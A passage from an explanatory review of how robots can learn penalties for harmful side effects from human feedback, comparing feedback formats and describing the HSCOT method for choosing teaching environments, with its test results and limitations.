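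The comparison with fitted β doesn't isolate the effect of modelling rationality. Outside Freeway, the researchers generated the feedback with a softmax rule over the safe actions only, so the simulated person sometimes picks an inferior safe action but never an unsafe one. This matches the assumption that feedback is accurate whenever it arrives, and a method designed to handle mistakes has little to contribute there. Adaptive selection also had the correct penalties of 5 and 10 built in, whereas the researchers attribute the failures of the β method to a reward function that doesn't fully capture the two levels of harm.

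The method assumes that feedback is accurate and has no protection against the mistakes real owners could make. If the owner waves the robot through a room without noticing the vase, the method labels the shortcut "no harm". The classifier then extends that label to similar rooms, with no β to mark it as a possible mistake. In Freeway, the demonstrations and gaze data came from recordings of human players, but nobody has yet tested the method with people answering its questions, though Anand and Saisubramanian plan user studies.

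Their tests of fixed sequences give better evidence of the need to choose. Corrections were the most efficient single format but require constant supervision. Adding demo-action mismatch helped when it came before corrections in box pushing and after them in the vase domain. Approvals alone needed many more answers but worked well when combined with corrections. A designer could hardly have guessed the right order in advance, which supports letting the robot adapt.

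### Choosing where to ask

Recent work suggests that the choice of environment deserves as much attention as the choice of format. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a teacher who knows the true reward, rather than the learner, selects the feedback that will convey it as efficiently as possible. All feedback is free of errors, so each piece adds one or more of the linear inequalities described earlier.

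With five pieces of feedback of a single type, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards and switch-offs the largest. Comparisons needed 15 to 20 pieces to narrow the set about as far as demonstrations. With unlimited feedback, however, the paper proves that comparisons leave a smaller set than demonstrations, corrections or switch-offs. This is because, as in the room with two vases, a comparison can rank two paths that nobody would demonstrate.

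More feedback can't make up for an unsuitable environment. The paper proves that if another environment can reveal differences that the present one can't, some wrong reward will fit everything the learner could observe in the present one. In a house with vases but no rugs, for example, the learner can't find out about rugs, even from perfect feedback. The proposed method, HSCOT, therefore first picks environments one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most new inequalities. Then it picks pieces of feedback in those environments by the same rule.

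The tests used 50 small grid worlds and 50 lava mazes, with a fifth of each held back. HSCOT reached zero regret in the unseen grid worlds and nearly zero in the unseen mazes for every type of feedback. Randomly chosen feedback from the same environments, with the same budget, left some regret in both. HSCOT also needed fewer environments. With switch-offs in the mazes, it used 12 on average, compared with 15 for random selection. With demonstrations in the grid worlds, it used 4.3, compared with 5.2.

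In the mazes, the robot learned more from randomly selected switch-offs than from randomly selected comparisons, although switch-offs are in theory the weaker type of feedback. The simulated stops clustered just before the lava, whereas two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. Comparisons would have the same problem with a vase that only one in 20 recorded paths breaks. In more than 90% of random pairs, the two paths would not differ in whether they broke the vase, so comparing them would give no information about the penalty. A robot that asks for comparisons about a rare harm has to construct pairs in which only one path causes it.

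A household robot can't use HSCOT directly, because the method requires knowing the reward that the robot is trying to learn. A designer could use it beforehand to pick test rooms that would reveal any penalty in a plausible range. HSCOT also treats an inequality as settled after one piece of feedback, which is safe only if people never err. The robot would have to ask an owner with β = 0.25 each question several times. The paper leaves noisy feedback to future work.
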